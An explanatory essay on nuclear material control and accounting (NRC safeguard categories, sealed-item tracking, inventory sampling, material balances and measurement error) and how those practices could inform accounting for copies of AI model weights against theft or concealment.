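# Nuclear material accounting and the tracking of AI model weights

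## What is being counted, and why

Nuclear material accounting is the practice of recording all the plutonium, uranium-233 and enriched uranium at a facility and checking the record at set intervals against what is physically there. Governments require it because a few kilograms of these materials can be enough for a nuclear weapon. Losing control of an AI model's weights could also be dangerous, at least for the most capable models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they are enough to run it when combined with its architecture and software. Developers keep many copies of the weights on disks and in the memory of the machines that answer users' requests. Can a developer account for these copies as a nuclear facility accounts for its material, establishing how many exist, where each one is, and whether anyone has taken one?

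### Special nuclear material

US law classes plutonium, uranium-233, and uranium enriched in uranium-233 or uranium-235 as special nuclear material. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that matters for reactors and bombs. Enrichment raises that share to a few per cent for most power reactors and to 20 per cent or more for what regulators call high enriched uranium.

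*Material Control and Accounting of Special Nuclear Material*, part of the US Code of Federal Regulations, requires nearly every licensee who holds even one gram of such material to keep records of it and report on it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, plans its inspections around a much larger amount, called the significant quantity. This is roughly the amount of material from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded". The IAEA sets it at 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in high enriched uranium, or 75 kg of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to below 20 per cent.

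The significant quantity includes an allowance for material that a bomb-maker would lose in conversion and manufacturing, and it depends on assumptions about who the bomb-maker is. *The IAEA’s “Significant Quantity”* (Moore, 2025) explains that this is why it is wrong to treat the figure as the minimum that a bomb needs, as people often do. The US Department of Energy makes different assumptions and uses 4 kg for plutonium. Moore reckons that the IAEA would have to inspect about twice as often if it did the same, which it can hardly afford, so the figure reflects the agency's budget as well as physics.

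Still, having a threshold makes the accountant's job much easier. A plant that handles powders and solutions can't measure them exactly, so its operator can never vouch for every gram. But the most important loss to rule out is one of several kilograms, and the operator may be able to do that.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian facilities, similarly sorts special nuclear material (SNM) into three categories by how directly someone could use it in a weapon. The thresholds below come from the NRC's *Safeguard Categories of SNM*. Uranium-233 has the same thresholds as plutonium.

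| Category | Plutonium | Uranium-235, enriched to 20% or more | Uranium-235, enriched to 10–20% | Uranium-235, enriched to under 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I (strategic) | 2 kg or more | 5 kg or more | – | – |
| II (moderate significance) | over 500 g, under 2 kg | over 1 kg, under 5 kg | 10 kg or more | – |
| III (low significance) | over 15 g, up to 500 g | over 15 g, up to 1 kg | over 1 kg, under 10 kg | 10 kg or more |

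For mixed holdings the regulations use a formula. A site is in Category I if the following sum comes to 5,000 grams or more, counting only uranium-235 in high enriched uranium:

$$\text{grams of U-235} + 2.5 \times (\text{grams of U-233} + \text{grams of plutonium})$$

A site with 3 kg of such uranium-235 and 800 g of plutonium scores 3,000 + 2,000 = 5,000, which is exactly the Category I limit, although neither holding would reach it alone.

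Within Category I, the Code of Federal Regulations also classifies material by how easily a person could carry it off. The most sensitive subclass, Category IA, excludes items too large to hide on the body, sealed items weighing 50 kg or more, and containers holding so little material that a thief would need more than a hundred of them to collect a Category I amount.

The category determines how heavily a site must protect itself. According to NRC's *Categories of special nuclear material*, Category I facilities face the most stringent physical security and safeguards requirements. NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a proposed rule that was open for public comment until 27 July, would replace prescriptive physical-protection rules with performance-based ones. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed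 Changes* criticises the proposal as a whole but welcomes its stronger protection against theft for high-assay low-enriched uranium, a fuel in the upper part of the range below 20 per cent enrichment that many experimental small reactors need. The categories depend on judgements about what an adversary could do with the material, and regulators revise those judgements.

### Theft by insiders and diversion by states

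Nuclear accounting serves two purposes, and the two differ in whom they suspect.

Within a country, facilities and their regulators use accounting to guard against theft. NRC's *Nuclear Material Control and Accounting* requires each licensee to keep records of all the material it receives, holds, transfers and disposes of, and to check those records periodically against a physical inventory. NRC inspectors visit once or twice a year to see whether the system works. The system is meant mainly to guard against theft by employees. IAEA's *Use of Nuclear Material Accounting and Control for Nuclear Security Purposes*, a voluntary 2015 guide for facilities and national regulators, describes the malicious insider as someone with authorised access, knowledge of operations and time to act. This could be a manager, a contractor, a guard, or one of the people who keep the accounts. The operator is ultimately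 responsible for protecting the material.

The whole system is usually called material control and accounting. Control means the locks, seals, cameras and alarms, and accounting means the records and measurements. Bunn, in *IAEA Releases Guidelines on Nuclear Material Control and Accounting*, observes that only the control side has much chance of raising an alarm while a theft is in progress. Accounting might confirm days or weeks later that material is missing, which is still much better for a facility than never learning of the loss.

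International safeguards are meant to detect diversion by the state itself. A country that has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons accepts IAEA inspection of all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities, so that the agency can verify that none of it goes into weapons. The IAEA has described its role as that of an international auditor. It has to detect the diversion of a significant quantity early enough for other governments to respond, so the time it has depends on how quickly the material could be turned into weapon components. The IAEA estimates that this would take seven to ten days starting from plutonium or high enriched uranium metal, one to three weeks from pure compounds, one to three months from spent fuel, and three to twelve months from low enriched uranium.

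An auditor of states can't simply trust their records, because whoever keeps the records may be cheating. The IAEA plans for concealment methods that include falsified shipping records, dummy fuel assemblies in place of real ones, and material borrowed from another facility during an inspection. The agency therefore applies its own seals and cameras, takes its own samples, and checks the operator's measuring equipment.

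Both situations have a counterpart in AI. A developer that counts copies of its model weights to catch a thief is like the facility operator. It wants an accurate count and worries mainly about dishonest employees and intruders. A regulator or foreign government that wants to know whether the developer is hiding copies is like the IAEA. A ledger that only the developer maintains might work well for detecting theft but hardly at all for checking whether the developer is hiding copies.

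### Weights, checkpoints, replicas and copies

A modern AI model consists of a fixed structure of calculations, called its architecture, and a very large set of numbers that are adjusted during training until the model performs well. In a study of how to protect model weights, the research organisation RAND (2024) counts all learned parameters as weights, including those that engineers call biases.

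Four terms need fixing before anyone can count.

- A *checkpoint* is a saved state of a model during or after training. It often includes extra data that a developer needs in order to resume training from that point.
- A *copy* is any stored or in-memory set of data from which someone can recover a working version of the weights.
- A *replica* is a copy loaded into the memory of an accelerator, the kind of chip that runs AI models, to answer requests.
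- The *ledger* is the developer's record of every known copy, with its location, its custodian, its creation and its destruction. A copy with an entry in the ledger is a registered copy, and any other is unregistered.

The definition of a copy is deliberately broad. It includes compressed files and files split across several disks, provided the pieces are enough to reconstruct a working model. A narrower definition would be easier to apply, but it would miss files that a thief could use. Under this definition, most checkpoints and all replicas are copies.

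RAND argues that theft of weights matters because it spares the thief the cost of producing them. A developer needs data, algorithms and an enormous amount of computing, which for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, meant thousands of processor-years. Reported training costs were $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief still needs enough computing power to run the model and needs to know its architecture, which is hard to keep secret and which the structure of the weights may reveal. RAND put the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. These are 2024 figures for models that developers have long since surpassed, but the argument rests on the gap between the cost of making a model and the cost of running it.

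The thief also escapes supervision. Ordinary users reach a model through the developer's service, where the developer can watch for misuse, refuse requests and close accounts. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on private machines with no restrictions or monitoring. The developer also cannot recall the copy. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports on a Meta model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024.

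Plutonium differs from model weights in two ways that affect counting. Someone stealing plutonium a few grams at a time has to come back many times and could be caught on each visit, while someone stealing weights needs only one complete copy. Stolen weights can also be used sooner. The IAEA's conversion times for nuclear material run to weeks or months, but weights are usable as soon as the model is set up on suitable hardware, so discovering the theft two weeks later may be too late to prevent anything.

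Weights resemble the bulky items that US law leaves out of Category IA in one respect, their size. RAND noted that the weights of frontier models, the most capable of their day, already ran to terabytes, and expected this to make unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent. An engineer can, by contrast, memorise a model's architecture and take that knowledge elsewhere.

RAND points out that securing particular copies of a model's weights has no value once the developer has published them for anyone to download. Counting those copies has no value either. For unpublished models, somebody would have to decide which weights are dangerous enough to track. For nuclear material, the NRC can consult a table of isotopes and masses, but in 2024 RAND described the assessment of large-scale risk from AI models as a nascent field.

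### Three claims about copies

A developer who announces that all copies are accounted for could mean any of three things:

1. Every registered copy is present. Each copy with an entry in the ledger is where it should be.
2. No unregistered copy exists inside the organisation. "Inside" includes machines that the developer rents from a cloud provider as well as those it owns.
3. No copy exists outside the organisation.

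These claims are easy to confuse. Suppose the ledger lists 400 copies and an audit finds all 400, but last month an engineer chasing a bug saved another copy to a shared disk and forgot about it. The audit was accurate and every registered copy is present, but the organisation also holds an unregistered one. Now suppose instead that the engineer made no extra copy, but an intruder read the weights from one of the 400 and sent them to a server abroad. The audit would still find all 400, and a search of every disk in the company would find no extra copy. Only the claim about copies outside the organisation would be false, and that is the claim the developer cares about most.

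The claims also require different checks. To confirm that registered copies are present, an auditor goes down a list. To check for unregistered copies within the organisation, the auditor has to search every place where one could be, which is a much larger but finite job. Nobody can search the rest of the world, so the best available evidence about copies there is indirect: records of what left the organisation's machines, or signs that somebody else is running the model.

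The IAEA arrived at a similar division. For states under comprehensive safeguards, it has three objectives: to detect diversion of declared material at declared facilities, undeclared production or processing at those facilities, and undeclared material or activities anywhere in the state. Its inspectors concentrated on declared material until the agency discovered undeclared material and activities at undeclared locations in some states with comprehensive agreements. In 1993 it began a programme to verify that states' declarations were complete as well as correct. This led in 1997 to the Model Additional Protocol, a further agreement that extends what states must report and what inspectors may visit. Even where both agreements are in force, the IAEA's most favourable finding rests on the absence of any indication of diversion or undeclared activity, and is not an absolute assurance.

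The parallel is close for the first two claims and weaker for the third. The IAEA's widest search is limited to the territory of a state that has signed an agreement and must answer the agency's questions. But a stolen copy of a model may be held by someone with no such obligation, in a country the developer can't identify.

A sufficiently accurate inventory can reveal the theft of plutonium because the stolen material is no longer in the facility. However, the NRC warns that even a zero difference between the books and the physical inventory is not evidence that nothing has been stolen, because measurement errors can mask a real loss. Copying a file of model weights leaves the original in place, so a developer's count can be exact and still be the same before and after a theft.

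## How nuclear facilities track items and take inventory

Staff at a nuclear plant can't measure loose powders and solutions exactly, but they can count sealed, numbered containers if they know what each one held when it was sealed. Counting containers this way is called item accounting, and it is the closest nuclear equivalent to keeping a ledger of model copies.

An American fuel plant might receive a shipment of 20 identical steel cans of uranium oxide powder. Each can contains 5 kg of uranium enriched to 19 per cent, and so 950 grams of uranium-235. The plant is allowed to hold more than 10 kg of uranium-235 in uranium of this kind, which puts it in Category II. Its operator must write a plan for controlling and accounting for the material, and the NRC makes the approved plan a condition of the licence. The NRC's *Acceptable Standard Format and Content for the Fundamental Nuclear Material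 Control Plan* describes what the agency expects the plan to contain. An operator may depart from this guidance if another method works as well, but must still follow the regulations.

### Receiving the can

The shipper seals the shipping container, checks the seal shortly before departure, and sends the receiver the serial numbers of the container and the seal. When the shipment arrives, staff count the containers, read their numbers, examine the seals, weigh everything and compare the results with the shipper's papers. The NRC's *Shipping, Receiving, and Internal Transfer of Special Nuclear Material* (2017) puts these checks first because they can reveal theft or substitution during transport, as well as packing and clerical mistakes. Staff have three working days to inspect each shipping container. If one looks damaged, they should confirm within 24 hours that nothing is missing from it.

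An intact seal can't tell the receiver whether the can held 950 grams in the first place. The receiver therefore measures the mass of the powder, the concentration of uranium in it and the share of uranium-235, and compares the result with the shipper's figure. The two rarely agree exactly, since both contain measurement error. To judge whether a difference is large, the receiver combines the two standard errors, $\sigma_S$ for the shipper and $\sigma_R$ for the receiver:

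$$\sigma_{\text{combined}} = \sqrt{\sigma_S^2 + \sigma_R^2}$$

If the standard errors for the whole shipment are 40 grams and 30 grams, the combined error is 50 grams. A Category II plant must investigate a difference that exceeds both twice the combined error, here 100 grams, and a fixed floor of 300 grams of uranium-235 (200 grams for plutonium or uranium-233). A difference of 150 grams would be unlikely to arise by chance, but the plant does not have to investigate it because it is below the floor.

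A thief could exploit such a floor by taking a little from every shipment. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Formula Quantities of Strategic Special Nuclear Material* (1987) sets a stricter rule for Category I plants, which hold the most dangerous material. For each type of material, they must also add up their shipper-receiver differences over six months and investigate the measurements if the net total exceeds 0.1 per cent of the amount received or one formula kilogram, whichever is larger. A formula kilogram is 1,000 grams on the weighted formula that defines Category I, which is equivalent to 400 grams of plutonium.

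If a large difference between the shipper's and receiver's figures remains after the arithmetic is checked, the receiver remeasures the material and asks the shipper to do the same. If they still disagree, they send samples to a referee laboratory. Both then usually record whichever of the two original figures is closer to the laboratory's, unless their contract provides otherwise.

Both parties also report the transfer to a national database. The Code of Federal Regulations requires the shipper to file by the end of the next working day and the receiver to file within ten days of receiving the material. If a shipment never arrives, the database therefore contains a shipper's report with no matching report from the receiver.

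### Custodians, labels and seals

The plant now creates an item record for the can, listing its identification number, chemical form, physical description and location, and how much uranium and uranium-235 it contains. The identification number may be on the seal, stamped into the metal, or printed on a label that can't be peeled off and reused. The NRC expects the recorded location to be precise enough for staff to find any item within an hour.

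The record also assigns the can to an area. Operators usually divide a plant into material balance areas, bounded parts of the site for which staff record all material entering, leaving and present. Where staff open containers and process the contents, they have to measure what crosses the boundary. In a storeroom they can rely on each container's identity and earlier measurement. The NRC calls an area tracked this way an item control area. The books and the physical inventory normally differ somewhat in a processing area, but they should match in a storeroom, so measurement error can't explain a missing can there. Dividing the plant also narrows the search when something goes missing.

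Each area has a custodian, a named individual responsible for all the material in it and for the records of what comes in and goes out. The NRC advises against giving one person two areas, because that person could then vouch for both ends of a transfer. Other duties are separated too. The manager of the accounts must not answer to anyone in charge of production, and the people who make the measurements must not run the programme that checks their quality. A Category II plant must be able to detect falsified records that conceal a diversion by a single employee in any position, or by two people working together, at least one of whom has authorised access to the material.

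The seal on the can is a tamper-indicating device, whose main purpose is to leave evidence if somebody opens the container. It may be an adhesive strip, a wire loop, a fibre-optic cable or a padlock. For each seal, the plant records the serial number, the container, who applied it and who verified that it was on properly. The plant keeps unused seals locked up, and should generally give the people authorised to apply them no more than a day's supply. The officer in charge of the stock takes no part in applying or destroying seals. Staff crush each seal after removing it so that nobody can reuse it on another can.

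These precautions matter because the plant relies on the seal when it reuses an earlier measurement. To use a March measurement in November, the plant needs reason to believe that nobody has added or removed anything since. Uranium can't leave the can without somebody opening it, and anyone who opens it should break the seal. If the seal is intact in November and its number matches the record, the March figure still holds and staff can enter it without measuring again.

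The inference fails if somebody can remove a seal and put it back, fit a counterfeit with the same number, or get in through the side of the can. It also fails if material left the can between the measurement and the sealing. The NRC therefore wants operators to try to defeat a new type of seal themselves, or to rely on independent tests, before trusting the manufacturer's claims. It also wants the manufacturer to commit to protecting the plates and dies used to make the seals. Even a perfect seal can't correct the original measurement, so a 20-gram laboratory error in March will still be in the books in November.

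Seals save a great deal of work because a plant with hundreds of measured cans can check their numbers and seals instead of sampling and analysing the powder. If the plant locks 50 cans in one sealed cabinet, staff may need to check only the cabinet.

If someone opens a sealed can, the broken seal goes unnoticed until somebody checks it. Portal monitors, which are radiation detectors built into exit doorways and vehicle gates, can raise an alarm sooner. They are less reliable for uranium than for plutonium, because uranium emits little penetrating radiation and a thief can block much of it with a thin layer of lead. Sites therefore often put a metal detector beside the radiation detector to detect the shielding.

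### Moving the can and taking it off the books

When the powder is needed for production, storeroom staff transfer the can to a processing area. They supply a document that gives the weight of the full can, the weight of the empty container and the details of the seal. Staff in the receiving area should refuse a can that arrives without adequate papers. If they accept the can, they weigh it themselves and resolve any significant difference from the documented weight before they remove the contents.

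Category I plants must have signed documents for every transfer between custodians. The NRC expects one other person to countersign a transfer within a material access area, the walled zone around the most sensitive material, and two people to countersign when the material leaves the zone. This is one of several safeguards against a dishonest employee. Most plants now record these transfers electronically, with digital signatures.

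Once an operator breaks the seal and empties the can into the process, the can ceases to exist as an item. Staff destroy the seal and record its destruction, and the 950 grams become part of the plant's material in process. The uranium is still on the plant's books, but from then on staff can account for it only by measurement. It leaves the books when the plant ships it elsewhere, discards it as measured waste or releases it in effluent. The plant may destroy the can's location record 14 days after the item ceases to exist, but it must keep its records of receipts and disposals until the NRC terminates the licence.

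### Checks between inventories

A full inventory is disruptive, so plants check a sample of items between inventories. The NRC suggests doing this every two weeks for plutonium, uranium-233 and high enriched uranium, and monthly for uranium enriched to 20 per cent or less. Staff pick entries at random from the records and check whether the items are where they should be. They also pick items at random from the storage areas and look them up in the records. Finally, they check a sample of the production records for items the plant has recently created or used up.

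Checking in both directions matters because the two searches find different problems. Searching the shelves for each can listed in the books can reveal a missing can, but not one that nobody entered. Finding an unentered can requires checking the cans on the shelves against the books. This second search covers only the places where the plant stores material, so it would miss a can hidden in a workshop cupboard.

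The Code of Federal Regulations requires Category I plants to use sampling that has at least a 99 per cent chance of detecting item losses that total five formula kilograms across the plant. The time limit for detection depends on the material's portability and location. For items in a vault or an isolated, permanently controlled area, the limit is 30 days for the most portable material and 60 days for less portable material. For items elsewhere in the material access area, it is three working days for the most portable material and seven days for less portable material.

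Category II plants may exclude from this programme items that exist for less than 14 days and items that contain less than 300 grams of uranium-235, or less than 200 grams of plutonium or uranium-233. The total in these small items must stay below a limit, which is 17 kg of uranium-235 for uranium enriched to between 10 and 20 per cent. The NRC still expects each exempt item to have a unique identity and an entry in the records.

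### Taking a physical inventory

At set intervals, the plant must determine what it actually holds, independently of its records. The accounting staff issue written instructions that assign each task and specify the measurements to make. Just before the count, they print a list of everything the plant should have according to its records.

The count starts with a cut-off, when staff stop moving material between areas, or control the movements closely, so that they count everything exactly once. Otherwise, they could count a can twice or miss it if it moved from the storeroom to the processing line on the morning of the count. The records need a cut-off too. If a shipment left before the count but a clerk entered it a day late, the books would still list the material during the count, and the plant would seem to have lost it.

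Operators then shut down the equipment, empty and flush the pipes, and put the material they remove into a measurable form, such as containers of solution or oxide. Some material always clings to the inside of pipes, filters and ducts. If the amount is significant, staff estimate it by measuring its radiation from outside the equipment. Enrichment plants may instead leave their machines running and estimate the contents.

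Inventory teams then go through the plant and find every item on the list, without sampling at this stage. At a Category II plant, the NRC expects them to confirm by number that every listed item is present and to examine every seal. The teams also have to list anything they find that isn't in the books, because the physical inventory must include all the material the plant possesses.

Staff must then establish how much material each item contains. They measure anything that has not been measured before. They accept earlier measurements for items that have intact seals or are kept in a controlled store that protects them equally well. Other previously measured items need new evidence, because someone could have opened one and closed it again. The plant can remeasure all of these items or, with the NRC's approval, a random sample. Weighing an item may be enough if its composition is unlikely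 to have changed. It is not enough if, for example, a powder may have absorbed moisture, because the added water could offset the weight of missing uranium.

### How many containers to remeasure

Suppose a storeroom has 1,000 unsealed containers and somebody has replaced the contents of 10 with something worthless of the same weight. How many containers must staff remeasure to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 10?

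It is easier to work out the chance of finding none. The first container drawn at random is sound with probability 990/1,000. If it is sound, 989 sound ones remain among 999, and so on. The chance that all $n$ containers in the sample are sound is

$$P(\text{none}) = \frac{990}{1000} \times \frac{989}{999} \times \cdots \times \frac{990-n+1}{1000-n+1}$$

The sample is large enough when the chance of missing all ten defects is 0.05 or less. Staff have a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one defect if they remeasure 100 containers, and an 89 per cent chance if they remeasure 200. The chance of missing all ten is 0.0505 with 257 containers and 0.0498 with 258, so they need to remeasure 258.

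The number of containers staff must check depends heavily on how many are defective. If only one of the 1,000 were defective, they would have to check 950 for the same 95 per cent chance of finding it. An auditor looking for a single unregistered copy of a model among 1,000 disks would also have to check 950, and might as well search them all. A nuclear plant can rely on sampling because a thief who wants a dangerous quantity has to empty several containers.

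The NRC builds this into a formula that it accepts for sampling plans. It asks for a 90 per cent chance of detecting the loss of a significant quantity, which for this purpose is 10 kg of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to below 20 per cent, or one formula kilogram of the more dangerous materials. (The IAEA's significant quantities are larger.) The number of items to remeasure is

$$n = N\left[1 - (0.10)^{x/g}\right]$$

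where $N$ is the number of items in the group, $x$ is the most that any of them contains, and $g$ is the significant quantity. With 1,000 containers of up to 1 kg of uranium-235 each, $x/g$ is 1/10, because a thief would have to empty 10 of them to collect 10 kg. The formula gives 206. Replacing 0.10 by 0.05 gives 259, one more than the exact calculation, so the formula is a good approximation that errs slightly on the safe side.

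If staff find a defect, they draw a second sample of the same size. If that sample also contains a defect, they remeasure every unsealed item.

Both calculations assume that the thief empties each container completely and that staff recognise any emptied container they test. A thief could instead take a few grams from each of several hundred containers. Many more containers would then be altered, but each would be harder to recognise. Staff usually treat a container as defective only if its new measurement differs from the old one by more than three standard deviations, and a small enough theft would stay within that limit.

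### Reconciliation and deadlines

Finally, the accounting staff add up what the teams found and subtract it from the total in the books. They calculate how large a difference measurement error alone could be expected to produce, and the plant has to investigate if the actual one is too large. They then adjust the books to match the physical inventory, and the adjusted figure becomes the opening balance for the next period. The deadline for all this runs from the first day of the inventory. The regulations in force in mid-2026 set these intervals:

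| | Category I | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest interval between physical inventories | 6 months | 9 months | 12 months |
| Time to reconcile, from the start of the inventory | 45 days | 60 days | 60 days |
| Longest interval between independent assessments of the system | 12 months | 18 months | 24 months |

After a Category I plant starts using its approved plan, it normally must take at least three inventories two months apart, and it can move to a six-month interval only once the NRC is satisfied with its performance. Enrichment plants that make Category III low enriched uranium inventory the uranium inside their running equipment at least every 65 days and everything else at least every 370 days. Sites outside these regimes, such as power reactors, must take an inventory every 12 months if their licence allows them more than 350 grams of special nuclear material,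 but they need not report the results to the NRC.

If a thief took material from a Category I plant the day after an inventory, the next inventory might not reveal the loss for six months, and reconciling the books could take another 45 days. That is far longer than the IAEA's conversion time for plutonium metal, so in the meantime the plant depends on its alarms and the item checks it makes every few days.

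## The material balance and its margin of error

The gap that accounting staff calculate at the end of an inventory, the book figure minus the physical one, is the inventory difference. The IAEA calls it material unaccounted for:

$$\text{inventory difference} = \text{beginning inventory} + \text{additions} - \text{removals} - \text{ending inventory}$$

The beginning inventory is the amount found in the previous count. Additions are mostly receipts, and removals are shipments and measured waste. Suppose a plant that makes plutonium fuel starts a period with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 2,000 kg, ships or discards 1,990 kg and counts 508 kg at the end. Its inventory difference is 500 + 2,000 − 1,990 − 508 = 2 kg, so 2 kg seem to be missing. A negative result would be an apparent gain.

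The equation works because dissolving, mixing and pressing plutonium can't create or destroy any of it. If all four figures were exact, the missing 2 kg would have to be somewhere outside the recorded stock. Staff do have to allow for radioactive decay. Plutonium-241, an isotope found in plutonium from power reactors, decays into americium with a half-life of 14.35 years. If it made up a tenth of a 500 kg stock, the stock would lose about 2.4 kg of plutonium to decay in a year.

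Every term must also come from a measurement. If a plant instead calculated its waste as what went in minus what came out, the inventory difference would be zero however much someone had stolen. The US rule for Category III plants requires them to base every quantity in the accounts on measured values, according to FindLaw's copy, current in January 2025.

### Holdup, waste and scrap

The missing 2 kg may still be in the building, as powder clinging to the equipment. Engineers call material that remains there after the clean-out "residual holdup." It can grow from one period to the next, and each increase appears in the books as an apparent loss. If staff later take the equipment apart and recover the powder, the books show an apparent gain.

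The radiation measurements used to estimate holdup can be imprecise. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, describes a system for measuring holdup at a Japanese plutonium fuel plant that had an overall uncertainty of about 15 per cent. By 1994 the plant had about 69 kg of plutonium unaccounted for. Even if all of it was holdup, the uncertainty was about 10 kg, more than the 8 kg that the IAEA counts as a significant quantity of plutonium.

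Plutonium in waste is also hard to measure. A reprocessing plant chops up spent reactor fuel, dissolves it and extracts the plutonium, but some plutonium stays in the chopped metal tubes and in sludges. Staff usually measure it by counting neutrons, but moisture and other contaminants containing light elements produce extra neutrons, which distort the result. The IAEA's international standard for measuring scrap is an uncertainty of 4 per cent, but Lyman puts the uncertainty at 10 to 50 per cent for heavily contaminated plutonium scrap.

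One remedy is to purify the scrap so that a laboratory can measure it properly. eCFR's *Nuclear material control and accounting for strategic special nuclear material*, the US rule for Category I plants, requires this for scrap with a measurement error above 5 per cent. The plant must recover the material within six months of the end of the inventory period, unless it can show that the uncertainty won't push its accounts over the legal limit.

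Poorly measured material also makes it easier for a dishonest operator to hide a theft. According to the IAEA, the operator can either take a small amount and let inspectors attribute the shortfall to measurement error, or falsify the records to match the theft. If the operator of the example plant took 8 kg and recorded an extra 8 kg of waste, the physical stock and the book stock would both fall by 8 kg, and the inventory difference would still be 2 kg. Inspectors could find that theft only by checking the waste themselves.

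### Random and systematic error

The usual yardstick for measurement error is the standard error of the inventory difference, which is the expected size of that difference, as one standard deviation, when nothing is missing. If each term in the example has an independent error of 0.2 per cent, the four errors are 1.0, 4.0, 3.98 and 1.016 kg. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

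$$\sigma = \sqrt{1.0^2 + 4.0^2 + 3.98^2 + 1.016^2} \approx 5.8 \text{ kg}$$

A difference of 2 kg is about a third of one standard error, which is unremarkable. Three standard errors, a common threshold for investigation, would be about 17.5 kg. But the plant could have lost 8 kg while measurement errors hid 6 kg of the loss. Errors at least that large in that direction occur about 15 per cent of the time.

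The calculation depends on whether the measurement errors are random or systematic. Random error varies from one measurement to the next and tends to average out. If the plant receives its 2,000 kg in 1,000 batches of 2 kg and measures each with a random error of 1 per cent, or 20 grams, the error on the total is 20 × √1,000 ≈ 632 grams, or 0.03 per cent. Systematic error, or bias, recurs in every measurement and so accumulates. A scale that reads 0.2 per cent high on every batch overstates the total by 4 kg, however many batches there are.

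A bias does much less damage when the same instrument measures material on its way in and on its way out. That scale would overstate the additions by 4.00 kg and the removals by 3.98 kg, and since the equation subtracts one from the other, only 20 grams of the error would remain. Independent errors of the same size would combine to about 5.6 kg. Coleman (2023), in *Uncertain to Unambiguous*, a guide from the nuclear company Westinghouse, gives the general formula. For a measuring system with relative random error $s$ and relative systematic error $r$, the contribution to the variance, which is the square of the standard error, is

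$$s^2 \sum m_i^2 + r^2\,(B + A - R - E)^2$$

Here $m_i$ is the mass of each item the system measured, and $B$, $A$, $R$ and $E$ are the amounts it measured in the beginning inventory, additions, removals and ending inventory. The bias term is small when these amounts balance and large when one of them has no counterpart. Coleman gives the example of a fuel plant that receives uranium as a fluoride and ships it as oxide inside fuel rods. The plant weighs and samples the two forms differently, so much of the bias in measuring one form does not cancel. A reprocessing plant has the same problem because it receives spent fuel and ships purified plutonium.

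When a sealed item appears in both inventories at the same recorded value, its mass cancels completely, along with any error in that value.

Staff must therefore leave unchanged items out when they calculate the standard error. The remaining items, added up over all four terms of the balance, make up the active inventory, the material whose measurement could have affected the result. Coleman tested a model that included the unchanged items, and it overestimated the active inventory by about 150 per cent and the standard error by nearly as much. A plant that includes them will set its alarm threshold too high.

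### When a US plant must investigate

US law limits both the standard error and the inventory difference. At a Category I plant, according to the eCFR, the standard error must be below 0.1 per cent of the active inventory. If the example plant took new measurements of everything, its active inventory would be 500 + 2,000 + 1,990 + 508 = 4,998 kg, and its standard error would have to be below about 5 kg. At 5.8 kg, it would exceed the limit, and the plant would have to investigate and report its poor measurements even though the 2 kg inventory difference was unremarkable.

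An inventory difference calls for investigation when it exceeds both three standard errors and a fixed threshold of 200 grams for plutonium or uranium-233, or 300 grams for uranium-235 in high enriched uranium.

Category III plants have looser limits. In FindLaw's text of the rule, twice the standard error must be below 9 kg of uranium-235 or 0.25 per cent of the active inventory, whichever is larger. The plant sets its alarm threshold to give a 90 per cent chance of detecting the loss of a quantity that the NRC specifies for each site, rather than at a fixed number of standard errors. The threshold therefore has to be about 1.28 standard errors below that quantity.

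Many of these plants also set tighter limits of their own. At Coleman's facility, a uranium-235 difference of less than two standard errors needs no action. The plant handles a difference of two to three standard errors through its ordinary system for correcting problems, and formally analyzes the cause of anything larger.

A high threshold avoids false alarms but misses many real losses. With a threshold of three standard errors, measurement error alone would trigger an alarm about once in 740 inventories. But if someone took 8 kg from the example plant, the chance of an alarm would be only 5 per cent. The loss would have to reach 27 kg for the chance to rise to 95 per cent.

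Coleman regards the annual balance at a commercial uranium plant as closer to a quality check on the accounts than a tool for detecting losses. If the difference ever crossed the NRC's threshold, he would expect the cause to be a failure of the accounting system, such as leaving a major type of material out of the equation. He recommends other methods for finding losses sooner.

Better instruments would lower all these figures. Under the Category I rule, staff must calibrate their instruments against standards traceable to national ones and regularly measure known samples. If a result falls outside limits that chance alone would exceed only one time in a thousand, the plant must stop using that measuring system for its accounts until it is back under control. Staff must also correct for the biases they find, but undetected biases remain in the accounts.

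### Miller's criticism

The IAEA's detection goals combine a quantity with a time limit. The quantities are the significant quantities already described, and Lyman gives the time limits:

| Material | Quantity to detect | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, unirradiated | 8 kg | 1 month |
| High enriched uranium, unirradiated | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
| Plutonium or high enriched uranium in spent fuel | As above | 3 months |
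| Uranium enriched to below 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |

"Unirradiated" here means not made intensely radioactive in a reactor. The one-month limit applies to abrupt diversion. For gradual diversion, the IAEA allows a year from the start, according to *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014). The IAEA may also relax the time limits in a state that has accepted the Additional Protocol if it has found no sign of undeclared material or activities there.

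The IAEA expects an uncertainty of 1 per cent at reprocessing plants. For a plant that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and closes its balance once a year, that gives a standard error of 80 kg. In the 1970s, advisers to the IAEA recommended that its methods have a 90 to 95 per cent chance of detecting a diversion, with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent.

To keep false alarms to 5 per cent, the plant must set its threshold 1.645 standard errors above zero, at about 132 kg. For a loss to have a 95 per cent chance of crossing that threshold, it must be another 1.645 standard errors larger. The smallest loss that the plant can detect this reliably is therefore

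$$(1.645 + 1.645) \times 80 = 3.29 \times 80 \approx 263 \text{ kg}$$

That is about 33 significant quantities. The chance of an alarm for smaller losses, assuming normally distributed errors, is as follows:

| Actual loss | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| 8 kg | 6% |
| 50 kg | 15% |
| 100 kg | 35% |
| 132 kg | 50% |
| 200 kg | 80% |
| 263 kg | 95% |

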